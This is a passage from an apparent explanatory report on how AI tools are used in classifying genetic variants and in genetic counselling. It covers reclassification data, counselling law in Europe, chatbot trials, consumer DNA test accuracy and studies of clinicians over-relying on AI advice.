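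The specialist can also read the papers that the software cites. Papers name the same variant in different ways, so the software may cite an experiment on a different variant from the patient's. Even if the variant is right, the experiment may have measured something that has little to do with the disease. Software can help choose which claims to check. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* tested language models on claims about cancer variants and the papers behind them. The best model judged 89% of the claims correctly. Curators who reviewed only the entries it flagged, less than 20% of the content, would catch over half of all errors. They would miss the rest, possibly nearly half, because those errors would be in entries the model hadn't flagged.

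Finally, the specialist can ask whether anyone has calibrated the prediction program for the gene in question by measuring how often its scores for that gene are right. The testing company Invitae calibrated its own gene-specific models before using them, as Pineda-Alvarez, Heald and colleagues (2023) report in *Machine learning models impact in reducing variants of uncertain significance*. *Scalable approaches for generating, validating and incorporating data from high-throughput functional assays* describes a similar method for models based on laboratory experiments that test many variants at once. A prediction earned 1 point on the company's own scale if such predictions were right at least 80% of the time for that gene, and 2 points if at least 95% of the time. When the researchers applied this to 3,474 uncertain variants, 436 (12.6%) moved to another class, including 309 that became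 benign or likely benign.

General calibration leaves more gaps. *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance* applied two widely used prediction programs to 1,092 uncertain variants in *LDLR*, a gene linked to inherited high cholesterol. The programs gave strong evidence of harm for 62 variants and disagreed on 99. For another 514 (47%), there wasn't enough prediction data to assign any evidence. A specialist who sees a "strong" rating for one of the 62 should still check how well the programs perform on *LDLR*. Illumina's program now shows an alert when a variant needs custom curation, so the specialist can at least see where the standard calculation may not apply.

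### How often do later data overturn a classification?

Laboratories can test their classifications over time, since new evidence eventually confirms or contradicts some of them. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers tracked how the classifications of more than two million variants changed as evidence came in. Invitae had classified all of these variants over eight years using Sherloc, its more detailed version of the ACMG rules. Yuya Kobayashi, who worked on the study at Invitae, describes the results in The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*.

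When new data settled a "likely pathogenic" or "likely benign" classification, the original classification was confirmed 99.9% of the time, although the target under the rules is only 90%. About 0.06% of reclassifications reversed the original result, for example from benign to pathogenic. About 80% of the uncertain variants that changed class were reclassified as benign or likely benign.

New data from other patients or public sources accounted for 30% of the reclassifications of uncertain variants. Another 10% came from tests ordered to settle the question, such as tests of relatives or of a patient's RNA, the working copy of a gene. Most of the rest, and the largest share overall, came from machine-learning models that weighed existing data more precisely. Geneticists helped develop the models, but Kobayashi gives no figure for how often a specialist corrected the models' output in an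 individual case, so it is unclear how much of the value came from the models and how much from the review.

The 99.9% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the company judged its earlier classifications by its later ones. An error repeated in both would count as a success, and one that nobody revisited would not count at all. Nine in ten uncertain variants have never changed class. Kobayashi concludes from the high figure that laboratories call many variants uncertain even though the evidence already exceeds the 90% target.

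Data from other laboratories support this to some extent. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* examined ClinVar, a public archive to which laboratories submit their classifications. Of 36,808 variants submitted as likely pathogenic between 2016 and mid-2019, laboratories had reclassified 796. They upgraded 625 to pathogenic and moved 165 to uncertain and 6 to benign or likely benign. So about 99% of the reclassified variants that reached a definite answer were pathogenic in the laboratories' later view. But 98% of the original classifications had not changed, and some of those may be wrong.

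A follow-up from November 2025, *The ten year evolution of Sherloc*, shows how much one large laboratory now depends on AI. When the researchers simulated removing every AI-related criterion from 615,341 recent classifications, 21% of the classifications changed. This measures dependence, not accuracy, but it means a fault in those models could affect a great many reports. Reversals fell from 0.45% under an early version of Sherloc to 0.011% under a recent one. Some of that fall may be because contrary evidence has had less time to appear against the recent classifications.

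The follow-up also gives some support for using points at all. If points work as the formula assumes, each extra point should multiply the ratio of upgrades to downgrades by about the same amount. The researchers found a close fit, with the score explaining 95% of the variation in the logarithm of that ratio.

A corrected classification helps only if it reaches the patient's doctor. In records from 5,158 patients at two genetics clinics in Seattle, at least 1.6% of the variant classifications were out of date compared with ClinVar, according to the Brotman Baty Institute, a local research centre.

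### What stays hidden from the specialist

Specialists can check the points only for variants that the software shows them. In the 100,000 Genomes data, 19% of the variants that eventually explained a patient's disease were missing from the software's shortlist. Some programs make it easier than others to look beyond the shortlist. The program that Madenidou and colleagues tested produces a short list of "most likely" variants and a longer one of "candidates", so a specialist who isn't satisfied with the short list can check the longer one. The company doesn't publish the algorithm that assigns variants to the lists, but the program shows the evidence for each variant it picks.

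Flaws in a program's training data are even harder to see. *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance* describes a model that was trained on ClinVar and then used to classify 40,894 uncertain variants in hereditary cancer genes. The model classified 47% as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 22% as benign or likely benign, and left 31% uncertain. Of the variants it resolved, 68% were classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, compared with 25% of those that laboratories resolved in the ClinVar study and about 20% at Invitae.

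The researchers attribute the high figure to the fact that most of the uncertain variants in ClinVar come from people who had a hereditary cancer test, who are more likely to have damaging variants. That can't be the whole explanation, because Invitae's patients had also been referred for genetic testing and most of their resolved variants were harmless. This comparison doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because resolved variants aren't a random sample. A harmless variant is often easy to recognise once it turns up in enough healthy people. But a laboratory should want a good explanation for the high figure before using the model. The model also called a variant pathogenic at a probability of 80%, below the 90% in the ACMG rules. With a threshold of 95%, it would still have called 27% of the variants pathogenic.

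A specialist with one patient's report would see none of this, only a plausible probability, such as 0.85, for a single variant.

Ancestry can also distort the evidence. Dawood, Coyote-Maestas and Gallego Romero (2024) found that evidence from computer predictions and population frequencies worked less well for people of non-European ancestry, but evidence from large-scale laboratory experiments didn't have this problem. A specialist can't correct a prediction for a bias of unknown size, but can give more weight to experimental evidence if it exists.

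### What did people add when AI did the reading?

Language models can now search the literature for evidence about a variant, a task that takes specialists a lot of time. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, Saadat and Fellay (2026) tested two OpenAI models on papers that ClinGen's experts had already assessed. The models received a full paper and a variant's details, and had to report whether experiments showed that the variant was damaging or harmless, and how strong the evidence was.

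The stronger model, o4-mini, correctly judged whether a variant was damaging or harmless in 96% of the cases it decided. The other, GPT-4o mini, called variants damaging 63% of the time when the experts had found them harmless. Its overall score was still high because most of the variants in the test were damaging. For 26% to 30% of the papers, the models couldn't match the patient's variant to one in the paper. The researchers designed the system to give no answer in those cases, which is safer than guessing but leaves the specialist to read the paper.

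Both models rated strength poorly, choosing the correct one of four levels only about 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the heart case, a mistake of this kind determined whether the variant was classified as likely pathogenic or uncertain. Experts supplied the correct answers for the test but did not review the models' output, so the study didn't measure how many errors a reviewer would have caught. The results do suggest that strength ratings need review, since about two in three were wrong. Both models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

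A laboratory can also limit a language model to part of the analysis. *OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses one only to extract evidence about hearing-loss variants from papers. A separate set of calibrated rules then classifies the variants from that evidence. This should be easier to check than a classification by the model itself, because the specialist can correct one piece of evidence and let the rules recalculate the result.

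Madenidou and colleagues compared AI with expert-chosen filters, using data from 120 patients with lupus or related diseases and 20 healthy people. The AI's "most likely" lists contained 2,906 variants, and the experts' filters left 8,391. The researchers then narrowed both sets to rare, ClinVar-listed variants in known lupus genes and read the literature on the remaining variants. Both methods led to the same two patients with a single-gene disease.

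The experts' filters also picked up four variants that the AI had ranked lower, three in *CYBB* and one in *ADA2*. None has turned out to cause a patient's illness, although the researchers think the *CYBB* variants deserve further study. Human review mostly removed variants in this study, which had too few confirmed cases (two) to estimate reliably how often the AI would miss one.

The researchers estimate that the shorter list would save 457 hours of work, assuming five minutes for each variant. That estimate is probably too high, because the AI's list left them with more of the slowest work, reading the literature. After the automatic filters, they had to do this for 78 variants from the AI's list and 56 from the experts' list.

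Reanalysis of old cases has produced the clearest benefit for patients. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study with Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard University, published in *NEJM AI*. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model the symptoms and filtered variants of 376 patients whose cases specialists had failed to solve, and asked it for the most plausible genetic explanation. At least two team members reviewed each candidate under the ACMG rules and settled disagreements by consensus. A certified laboratory had to confirm the variant before the finding counted as a diagnosis.

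This led to 18 diagnoses (4.8% of cases). Seven had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the team's records, so 11 patients (2.9%) received a new diagnosis. The yield is similar to that of Talos, an automated reanalysis tool that found new diagnoses in 5.1% of a large group of unsolved cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics*. The patient groups differed, so the figures don't show which method is better.

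The team had first tested the model on solved cases. It found the right gene and variant in two separate runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare diseases, but for only 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. Its confidence scores averaged 85.6 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. Reviewers of the unsolved cases could see these scores, which helped them decide where to look first but may also have influenced their judgement.

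People did a lot in this study that the model could not, including ordering further tests and confirming variants in the laboratory. The researchers didn't measure the false-positive workload or the reviewers' time, so we don't know how many wrong suggestions the reviewers rejected. How many hospitals could do the same depends on whether each diagnosis took a few hours of checking or weeks.

In one case, the model suggested a variant that was not on the list it had received. A child with early psychosis also had heart and immune problems, and the data contained a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22. The model suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing, a known cause of all these symptoms, and further sequencing confirmed the deletion. A specialist who checked only the listed variants would not have assessed it.

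## What can genetic counsellors protect people from, and what is beyond them?

Genetic counsellors usually talk to the patient before the laboratory receives a sample and again after it issues a report. They learn things that the software may not have, such as which relatives fell ill and what the patient wants to know. This information sometimes exposes an error in the analysis, but more often it helps counsellors limit the harm that a result can do, whether or not the result is correct.

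| Counsellor's task | Harm it can prevent | Does it correct the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the test answers the question | False reassurance from a test that couldn't have found the cause | No, but it can stop the wrong test from going ahead |
| Obtaining informed consent | Findings or insurance problems that the patient never agreed to risk | No |
| Protecting the right not to know | Distress from unwanted knowledge | No |
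| Explaining uncertainty | Unnecessary surgery, or missed screening | No, it limits the consequences |
| Comparing the result with the family history | Treatment based on a wrong result | Sometimes, if the laboratory looks again |
| Reaching relatives | A preventable illness in the family | Rarely, though relatives' tests can change a classification |

### Before the test

In *You Look Good in Those Genes*, Thraves describes a counsellor at a US hospital who reviews the patient's medical and family history, decides whether a genetic test makes sense, and chooses the condition or group of conditions to test for.

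Suppose a healthy woman's mother and aunt both had breast cancer young, and the counsellor puts her chance of carrying a pathogenic variant at 25%. A hospital test would find 90% of the variants she might have, while a cheap consumer test would find only 10%. If neither test gives false positives, her remaining chance of carrying a variant after a negative result is:

remaining chance = (0.25 × share missed) / (0.25 × share missed + 0.75)

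This is about 3% after the hospital test and 23% after the consumer test. The software may have worked perfectly both times, but she has learned almost nothing from the consumer test. A counsellor would advise her against it and might suggest testing the aunt first. If the aunt has a pathogenic variant, the laboratory knows exactly which variant to look for in the niece.

Software can now also help choose between a gene panel and broader sequencing. In a 2026 newsletter, the US National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC) describes RareDAI, a language model that sets out its reasoning before recommending one or the other. It outperformed general models such as GPT-4 by 10% to 20%. A counsellor can check whether the reasoning is based on the right family history.

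When seeking informed consent, the counsellor explains what the test might reveal and what could follow. US federal law, for example, stops health insurers and employers from refusing people because of a genetic result, but it doesn't cover life insurance or long-term care insurance. A patient who knows this can buy a policy before having the test. Consent can also limit what the laboratory looks for, which is important when software could search a whole genome for diseases the patient never asked about, but neither the advice nor the limits make the analysis more accurate.

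The right not to know matters most for diseases that doctors can't prevent. Suppose a man's grandfather had Huntington's disease and his mother has decided not to be tested. If the man tests positive for the variant that runs in her family, his mother almost certainly has it too. A counsellor can raise this before the test, when the man can still decide whether to go ahead and whom he would tell. The counsellor can also make sure the laboratory's system doesn't post the result to an online account as soon as it is ready. An accurate algorithm doesn't prevent this harm, because a correct result can reveal what someone chose not to know.

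### After the result

A counsellor can explain that a variant of uncertain significance is not normally a reason for surgery, and that the family history should still guide screening. This may prevent a serious mistake, but the counsellor can't make the result less uncertain. If the software has wrongly labelled a harmless variant "pathogenic" and the laboratory has missed the error, a clear and sympathetic explanation will make the patient more likely to act on the false result.

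The counsellor's best chance of correcting the algorithm is to notice a result that doesn't fit the family's medical history. Suppose a report attributes a severe childhood disorder to a variant that the patient's healthy 70-year-old father also carries. The laboratory may have mixed up samples, misread the DNA or misclassified the variant. The counsellor can ask the laboratory to repeat the test on a new sample and re-examine the evidence. But the variant may still be harmful, since some people carry a disease-causing variant and never fall ill.

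Wrong negative results are much harder to notice. Suppose 1,000 people have a test because of a worrying family history, 100 of them carry a pathogenic variant, and the software misses five. The laboratory then issues 905 negative reports, five of them wrong. All 905 patients have a worrying family history, so that history doesn't identify the five. A counsellor could ask the laboratory to recheck the results of patients with the most striking family histories, but not all 905.

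Reaching relatives can prevent illness in people who have never seen a doctor about their genes. HealthDay's *Online Tool Enables Communication of Genetic Testing Results With Family Members* (2026) reports on a University of Michigan study of 414 cancer survivors with a pathogenic variant. They listed 4,946 close relatives and used an online tool to invite 948 of them (19.2%). Of those invited, 32% enrolled, and 91.3% of those who enrolled ordered a test. About 277 people, or 6% of the relatives listed, therefore ordered a test, and most of the others were never invited.

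The researchers also randomly assigned some relatives a human navigator, which did not clearly increase testing. The odds of testing were 1.3 times as high with a navigator, but the plausible range was 0.8 to 2.1, so the navigator may have had a useful effect or none.

If the original classification is wrong, contacting relatives spreads the error through the family. But testing them can also expose it, for instance if several older relatives carry the variant and none has the disease.

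Counselling can also help people regardless of what an algorithm does. *The efficacy of genetic counselling for familial colorectal cancer*, a randomised trial from 2025, compared people who had counselling but no genetic test with a control group. Counselling reduced depression and anxiety.

### Laws that require a doctor or counselling

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2008) allows genetic tests for health purposes only under "individualised medical supervision". A state may make exceptions, but not for tests with important implications for the person's health, their family's health, or decisions about having children. For predictive tests, appropriate counselling must be available, and the counsellor must not push the person towards a particular choice. The protocol also protects a person's wish not to be informed and requires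 that they be told when a result could matter to relatives. It doesn't cover tests done for research or tests on embryos and foetuses.

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (2008), which is not an authoritative interpretation of the Protocol, a doctor must assess the person's situation through direct contact, and a telephone call alone is not enough. The report accepts that a state might permit some tests that people order themselves, or even carry out entirely at home. When choosing which tests to permit, the state should consider how easy the results are to interpret and whether treatment exists.

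Few countries have accepted these duties. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists six states that had ratified the protocol by November 2025: Czechia, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, Portugal and Slovenia. Finland, France, Iceland and Luxembourg had signed but not ratified it, and Germany and the UK had done neither. The protocol binds states, which must apply its rules to doctors and companies.

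Germany has a strict law of its own. The Bundestag's *Human Genetic Examination Act* (2009), usually known as the Genetic Diagnostics Act, allows only doctors to carry out diagnostic genetic examinations, and only doctors with a suitable specialist qualification to carry out predictive ones. As passed in 2009, it also contains these rules:

- The patient must consent in writing, and can decide how much to learn and whether to have the results destroyed.
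- For a predictive test, a qualified doctor must counsel the patient before the test and after the result, unless the patient has received written information about the counselling and waives it in writing.
- After a diagnostic test, the doctor should normally offer counselling, and must do so if the test reveals a condition that can't be treated.
- If relatives may carry a variant linked to a preventable or treatable disease, the counselling includes advice to recommend counselling to them.
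- The laboratory may give the result only to the doctor who commissioned the analysis. Only that doctor, or the one who did the counselling, may give it to the patient.

In Germany, a genetic counsellor without a medical degree can't take over this role, but another expert may join the session if the patient consents. Doctors who don't specialise in human genetics can qualify to counsel within their own field. DRZE's *Genetic Counselling*, a page from a German bioethics centre, reports the criticism that patients may not be able to tell these doctors' counselling from that of a specialist in human genetics.

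The German law probably does more than the protocol to keep a person involved in interpreting results. It lets a doctor delegate the laboratory analysis, but its definition of a genetic examination appears to include assessing the results, which would leave that assessment to the doctor. It doesn't specify how thoroughly a doctor must check the software's output. A doctor who accepts an automated classification and explains it carefully could comply with every rule on counselling and still pass on a mistake.

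The EU's diagnostics regulation, the IVDR, adds a weaker duty that applies in every member state. When healthcare providers use genetic tests, the state must ensure that patients receive relevant information, and that they have appropriate access to counselling if the test concerns a predisposition to an untreatable disease.

### What happens to tests bought abroad?

National rules on consumer genetic tests vary widely. *Legislation of direct-to-consumer genetic testing in Europe*, a 2017 survey, found that France and Germany "essentially ban" the tests, while Luxembourg and Poland may restrict them only through general laws on healthcare and patients' rights.

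A ban is hard to enforce against a company in another country. The German rules on medical examinations apply to doctors and the laboratories they commission, so if someone in Munich posts a saliva sample to an American company, there may be no German doctor or laboratory for the authorities to pursue. French law also lets the customer be fined up to €3,750 for ordering a test outside the permitted medical, research or legal settings. Under the IVDR, a foreign company that offers a diagnostic service online to people in the EU must use tests that meet EU standards, but this requirement doesn't provide the customer with a counsellor.

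A customer who receives a worrying result from abroad can take it to a doctor at home, who can order a proper test with the usual consent and counselling. But this protection comes after the customer has already learned something they might have preferred not to know.

### What the professional bodies ask of counsellors

In its position statement on AI, NSGC (2026) makes counsellors who use AI tools responsible for disclosing that use, verifying the accuracy of the AI's information, validating clinical interpretations and ensuring that decisions about the patient's care are appropriate. The society wants AI to complement counselling, not replace its human elements.

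These duties are realistic when the counsellor knows first-hand what the AI is describing. If a program drafts a note of an appointment, the counsellor was there and can correct it. A 2026 study summarised in the society's newsletter found that clinicians who edited such drafts mostly changed clinical facts, such as test orders (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), and less often the style (7.2%).

Validating a variant classification is much harder without the underlying data. It is also unclear whether the statement applies to AI that the laboratory used before the counsellor became involved. The laboratory may not report that a neural network chose which variants its staff saw, and a counsellor who doesn't know this can't disclose it. The counsellor could ask, but the statement doesn't require laboratories to answer.

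A 2025 statement from the Human Genetics Society of Australasia addresses an earlier stage, calling for human involvement before results are issued. Someone can still correct the algorithm's errors then, before they reach the patient. As with any laboratory review, whether they do depends on the evidence and time they have.

### Trials of automated counselling

The best-known trial, BRIDGE, ran from 2020 to 2023 and used a scripted chatbot, not a language model. Software searched health records in Utah and New York for people whose family history qualified them for a cancer gene test. The researchers randomly assigned 3,073 of these people to two groups, one invited to use the chatbot and the other to book an appointment with a genetic counsellor (Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2024, *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models*).

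The chatbot presented information that a team of specialists had written. Patients could also type questions, and the system emailed the counselling team any that it had no prepared answer for. Only eight patients in the chatbot group asked to meet a counsellor.

| Outcome | Chatbot (1,554 patients) | Counsellor (1,519 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the chat or appointment | 25.7% | 23.8% |
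| Ordered a genetic test | 15.0% | 18.1% |
| Completed a genetic test | 12.3% | 13.6% |

The researchers concluded that the two approaches were equivalent for completing the chat or appointment and for completing a test. They had decided in advance to treat differences within 11 percentage points for the first outcome and 5 for the second as equivalent. Five points is a wide margin when so few people have a test. The results are compatible with the chatbot producing up to 3.7 fewer completed tests per 100 patients, over a quarter of the counsellors' total. At the New York site alone, the researchers couldn't show equivalence for completed tests. Both outcomes measured uptake, so they don't show whether patients understood what they had agreed to.

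*Knowledge of cancer genetics and attitudes about genetic counseling and testing*, a trial published in June 2026, measured understanding. The researchers randomly assigned 866 women at elevated risk of breast cancer to conventional counselling or to online videos with direct access to a test and optional counselling afterwards. On a 12-point knowledge test, the average score rose from 6.87 to 8.66 with the videos and to 8.56 with conventional counselling. Women in the video group were also no less satisfied and judged their own risk no less accurately. This is good evidence that videos can teach the basics, but they can't detect when someone has left an important relative out of the family history.

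#### Language models

Evidence on language models is at an earlier stage. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, a small pilot from June 2026, tested a chatbot called Alex for people considering a hereditary cancer test. The developers restricted the information it could draw on and told it to refer other questions to staff. A review of the chat logs found no incorrect information. The sample was too small to show how often rare errors occur, and the team is planning a randomised trial at more than 19 sites.

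*Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results for Hereditary Cancer* (Coen, Del Fiol and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model chatbot that tells people they have a positive result. A mistake here could do more harm than one in general education before a test, because the person may be about to decide on surgery or tell a sister about the result.

Studies in general medicine suggest how much design and setting matter. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors assessed 888 answers that four public chatbots gave to patients' questions. They judged 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers problematic, depending on the chatbot, and 5% to 13% unsafe. Those models are now old, and the questions were about primary care, not genetics.

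In a more recent study, clinicians watched for danger while Google's specialised AMIE chatbot interviewed patients before their primary care appointments in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. The clinicians never had to intervene for safety in 98 conversations, though the true rate of necessary interventions could still be as high as about 3%. They found one invented statement and clarified clinical points in five cases. The patients also had a doctor's appointment soon afterwards, a protection that someone alone with a consumer DNA report doesn't have.

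None of these language-model studies randomly assigned people to either a language model or a genetic counsellor. The trials of scripts and videos can't supply that comparison, because developers can check every sentence of a script in advance but not every answer a language model might give.

Counsellors have been slow to adopt specialised chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, a survey published in May 2026, found that only 18 of 204 counsellors and students used genetics chatbots or recommended them to patients. Eleven of the 18 used them to inform relatives at risk. Non-users most often said the technology wasn't available or didn't fit how their clinic worked.

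### Is a chatbot better than no counselling?

The strongest argument for automation is that many people now get no counselling. Only about one in 15 cancer patients who should have a genetic test gets one, according to UA.News' *Online resource and coaching increased likelihood of genetic testing*. For the others, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no counselling. A chatbot can also answer questions at any hour and repeat an explanation as often as someone likes.

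The same article describes a Michigan trial of 793 adults who qualified for a genetic evaluation. Those offered a digital tool or telephone coaching were more likely than those who received usual care to have a test or say they intended to. Yet after a year only 10% of participants had been tested. Cost, privacy worries and fear also keep people from being tested, and better information removes only some of these obstacles.

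Critics of automation can reply that the trials have mostly reached people who already had fairly good access to care. Everyone in BRIDGE had recently seen a primary care doctor and had or created an online patient account. Of those with a recorded language or address, 98.7% preferred English and 96.4% lived in urban areas. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who live in remote areas or speak another language, whom supporters of automation often hope to help.

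*Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment*, a 2026 review, notes that most of these chatbots come from genetic testing laboratories, usually with help from genetics professionals. The laboratories have a conflict of interest because they earn money from the tests people order, so a clinic should check whether its chatbot explains the reasons not to be tested.

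The case for automation is strongest for basic education before a test, where the trials have found little or no loss. It is weaker after a positive or puzzling result, when the patient needs advice about their own family. A clinic could use the time saved to give more patients a counsellor after the test, though one under financial pressure might employ fewer counsellors instead. Most participants in Australian research described in the Royal Society of Victoria's *Should AI Analyse Patient Genetic Data?* were comfortable with AI analysing their data but strongly preferred to have a human professional as well.

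### The finished report and the shortage of counsellors

Most counsellors in clinics receive a finished report that lists the variants the laboratory chose to include, or states that there were none. It doesn't normally list the thousands of variants the filters removed, so the counsellor can't tell whether one of them explains the patient's illness. Some counsellors help to review variants before the report is written, as at Boston Children's Hospital, but they too may see only the variants the software kept.

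A counsellor in a clinic can still ask which genes the test covered, whether it could detect a missing piece of a gene, and whether the laboratory knew that the patient's uncle was also affected. The answers may justify another test or a reanalysis. But they won't reveal a flaw in a prediction program's training data, or a population database that includes too few people of the patient's ancestry, unless the laboratory already knows about these problems.

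There are also too few counsellors to see everyone. Suppose 5% of the two million adults in a region qualify for a cancer gene test, and a counsellor can see five new patients a day for 220 days a year. Seeing all 100,000 people once would take one counsellor about 91 years. Each person who tested positive would need at least one more appointment, and some would have a dozen relatives to contact.

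### Consumer tests without a professional

Someone who buys a test online may never speak to a counsellor. Many companies let customers download their raw data, the long list of readings behind the report, which customers can then upload to another website that searches for disease variants. The company may have carefully checked the readings in its own health reports, but it doesn't usually validate the rest of the file for medical use.

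In 2018 Tandy-Connor and colleagues at Ambry Genetics, a US laboratory, retested variants that patients had found in data from consumer genetic tests, and 40% were false positives. The laboratory also considered some of the real variants harmless, although the consumer service had linked them to a higher risk. The study covered only 49 patients, whose doctors had sent them for confirmation, so the 40% doesn't apply to all the readings in a typical customer's file, nearly all of which are correct.

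A much larger study points to a worse problem with rare variants. Weedon and colleagues (2021) compared DNA chips with sequencing in nearly 50,000 participants in UK Biobank, a research project. Many consumer companies use similar chips, which check preselected positions instead of reading every base. When the chip reported a rare disease-causing variant in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*, sequencing confirmed it only about 4% of the time. The chip also missed about two-thirds of these variants that sequencing found.

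A chip can be very accurate overall and still perform this badly because the variants are so rare. If one person in 10,000 carries a variant and the chip wrongly reports it in one in 1,000 people without it, the chip will produce about ten false positives for each true carrier. The chip's software also has trouble recognising rare variants because it has few or no carriers to compare.

The Human Genetics Society of Australasia's *Recommendations for online and direct-to-consumer genomic testing* advises people to have results from these tests confirmed in an accredited diagnostic laboratory before using them to decide on treatment, screening or testing relatives. A counsellor would normally arrange this, and could prevent a healthy woman from having surgery for a variant she doesn't carry. But a customer who receives a false negative has no worrying result to confirm, so may never contact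 a counsellor.

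## Do human reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of an algorithm's mistakes, but they also accept many they could have corrected and sometimes reject correct output. Most of the evidence comes from physicians who diagnosed fictional patients or read medical images, and some comes from recruiters and bankers. It shows how trained people generally respond to wrong output, but a laboratory can't use it to estimate how often its own clinical scientists will miss a misclassified variant.

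### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

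The physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Only half of the recommendations offered to the second group were wrong, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points, if both groups did equally well on the rest. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

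An error rate of 50% is far higher than most laboratories would tolerate. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that was usually right. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians recorded their own answers, then saw those of an AI system called CORA with the medical sources it cited, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

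The published counts also make it possible to work out how CORA would have done alone:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608** |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. They corrected 31 of its 92 errors but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. Those cases make up about 10% of its correct answers, roughly twice the share at which reviewers who catch a third of the errors would break even at this error rate. The physicians could still have improved on CORA's score, because either they or CORA had the right answer in 692 decisions. Always choosing correctly between the two would have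 given a score of 94%.

Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong one. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support in the cited sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported CORA. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. But a specialist could easily make the same mistake when variant software cites a real paper that doesn't support its conclusion.

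### Did the software cause the mistake?

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong result might have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could distinguish such mistakes from those influenced by the software because it produced suggestions even when the physician couldn't see them. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, some with the suggestions on screen and some without.

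When the software's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't. Most of the agreement was therefore probably not caused by the software, and the 17-point difference could be chance in a study this small. Overall, the suggestions increased how often physicians included the right diagnosis in a list of up to three, from 62.3% of consultations to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the software.

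A larger trial in lung pathology had similar results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings, in which the software was wrong 120 times (2.3%). The pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without AI. They abandoned a correct diagnosis for the software's wrong one in only 12 readings.

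By the usual definition, that is very little automation bias. But the pathologists corrected less than a quarter of the software's errors (at most 27 of 120). Cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. A hospital that counted only the 12 harmful changes would think its review was working well, even though it was catching few of the software's mistakes.

Time pressure may make matters worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias in its purest form at a rate of about 7%. A time limit didn't make it significantly more frequent, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect a change. But average performance fell more than the researchers would have expected from the time limit alone, which they attribute to closer agreement with wrong output. This is a reason to worry about a laboratory that allows two minutes for each report.

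### What earlier experiments found

Radiologists were among the first specialists to work with this kind of software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

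| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. As in the Spanish study, harder images may explain part of the gap. The researchers also invented the suggestions, so the experiment didn't test a real product.

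People may also be too ready to accept advice, whatever its source. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A senior colleague's wrong opinion on a genetic variant could therefore mislead a reviewer as much as a program's.

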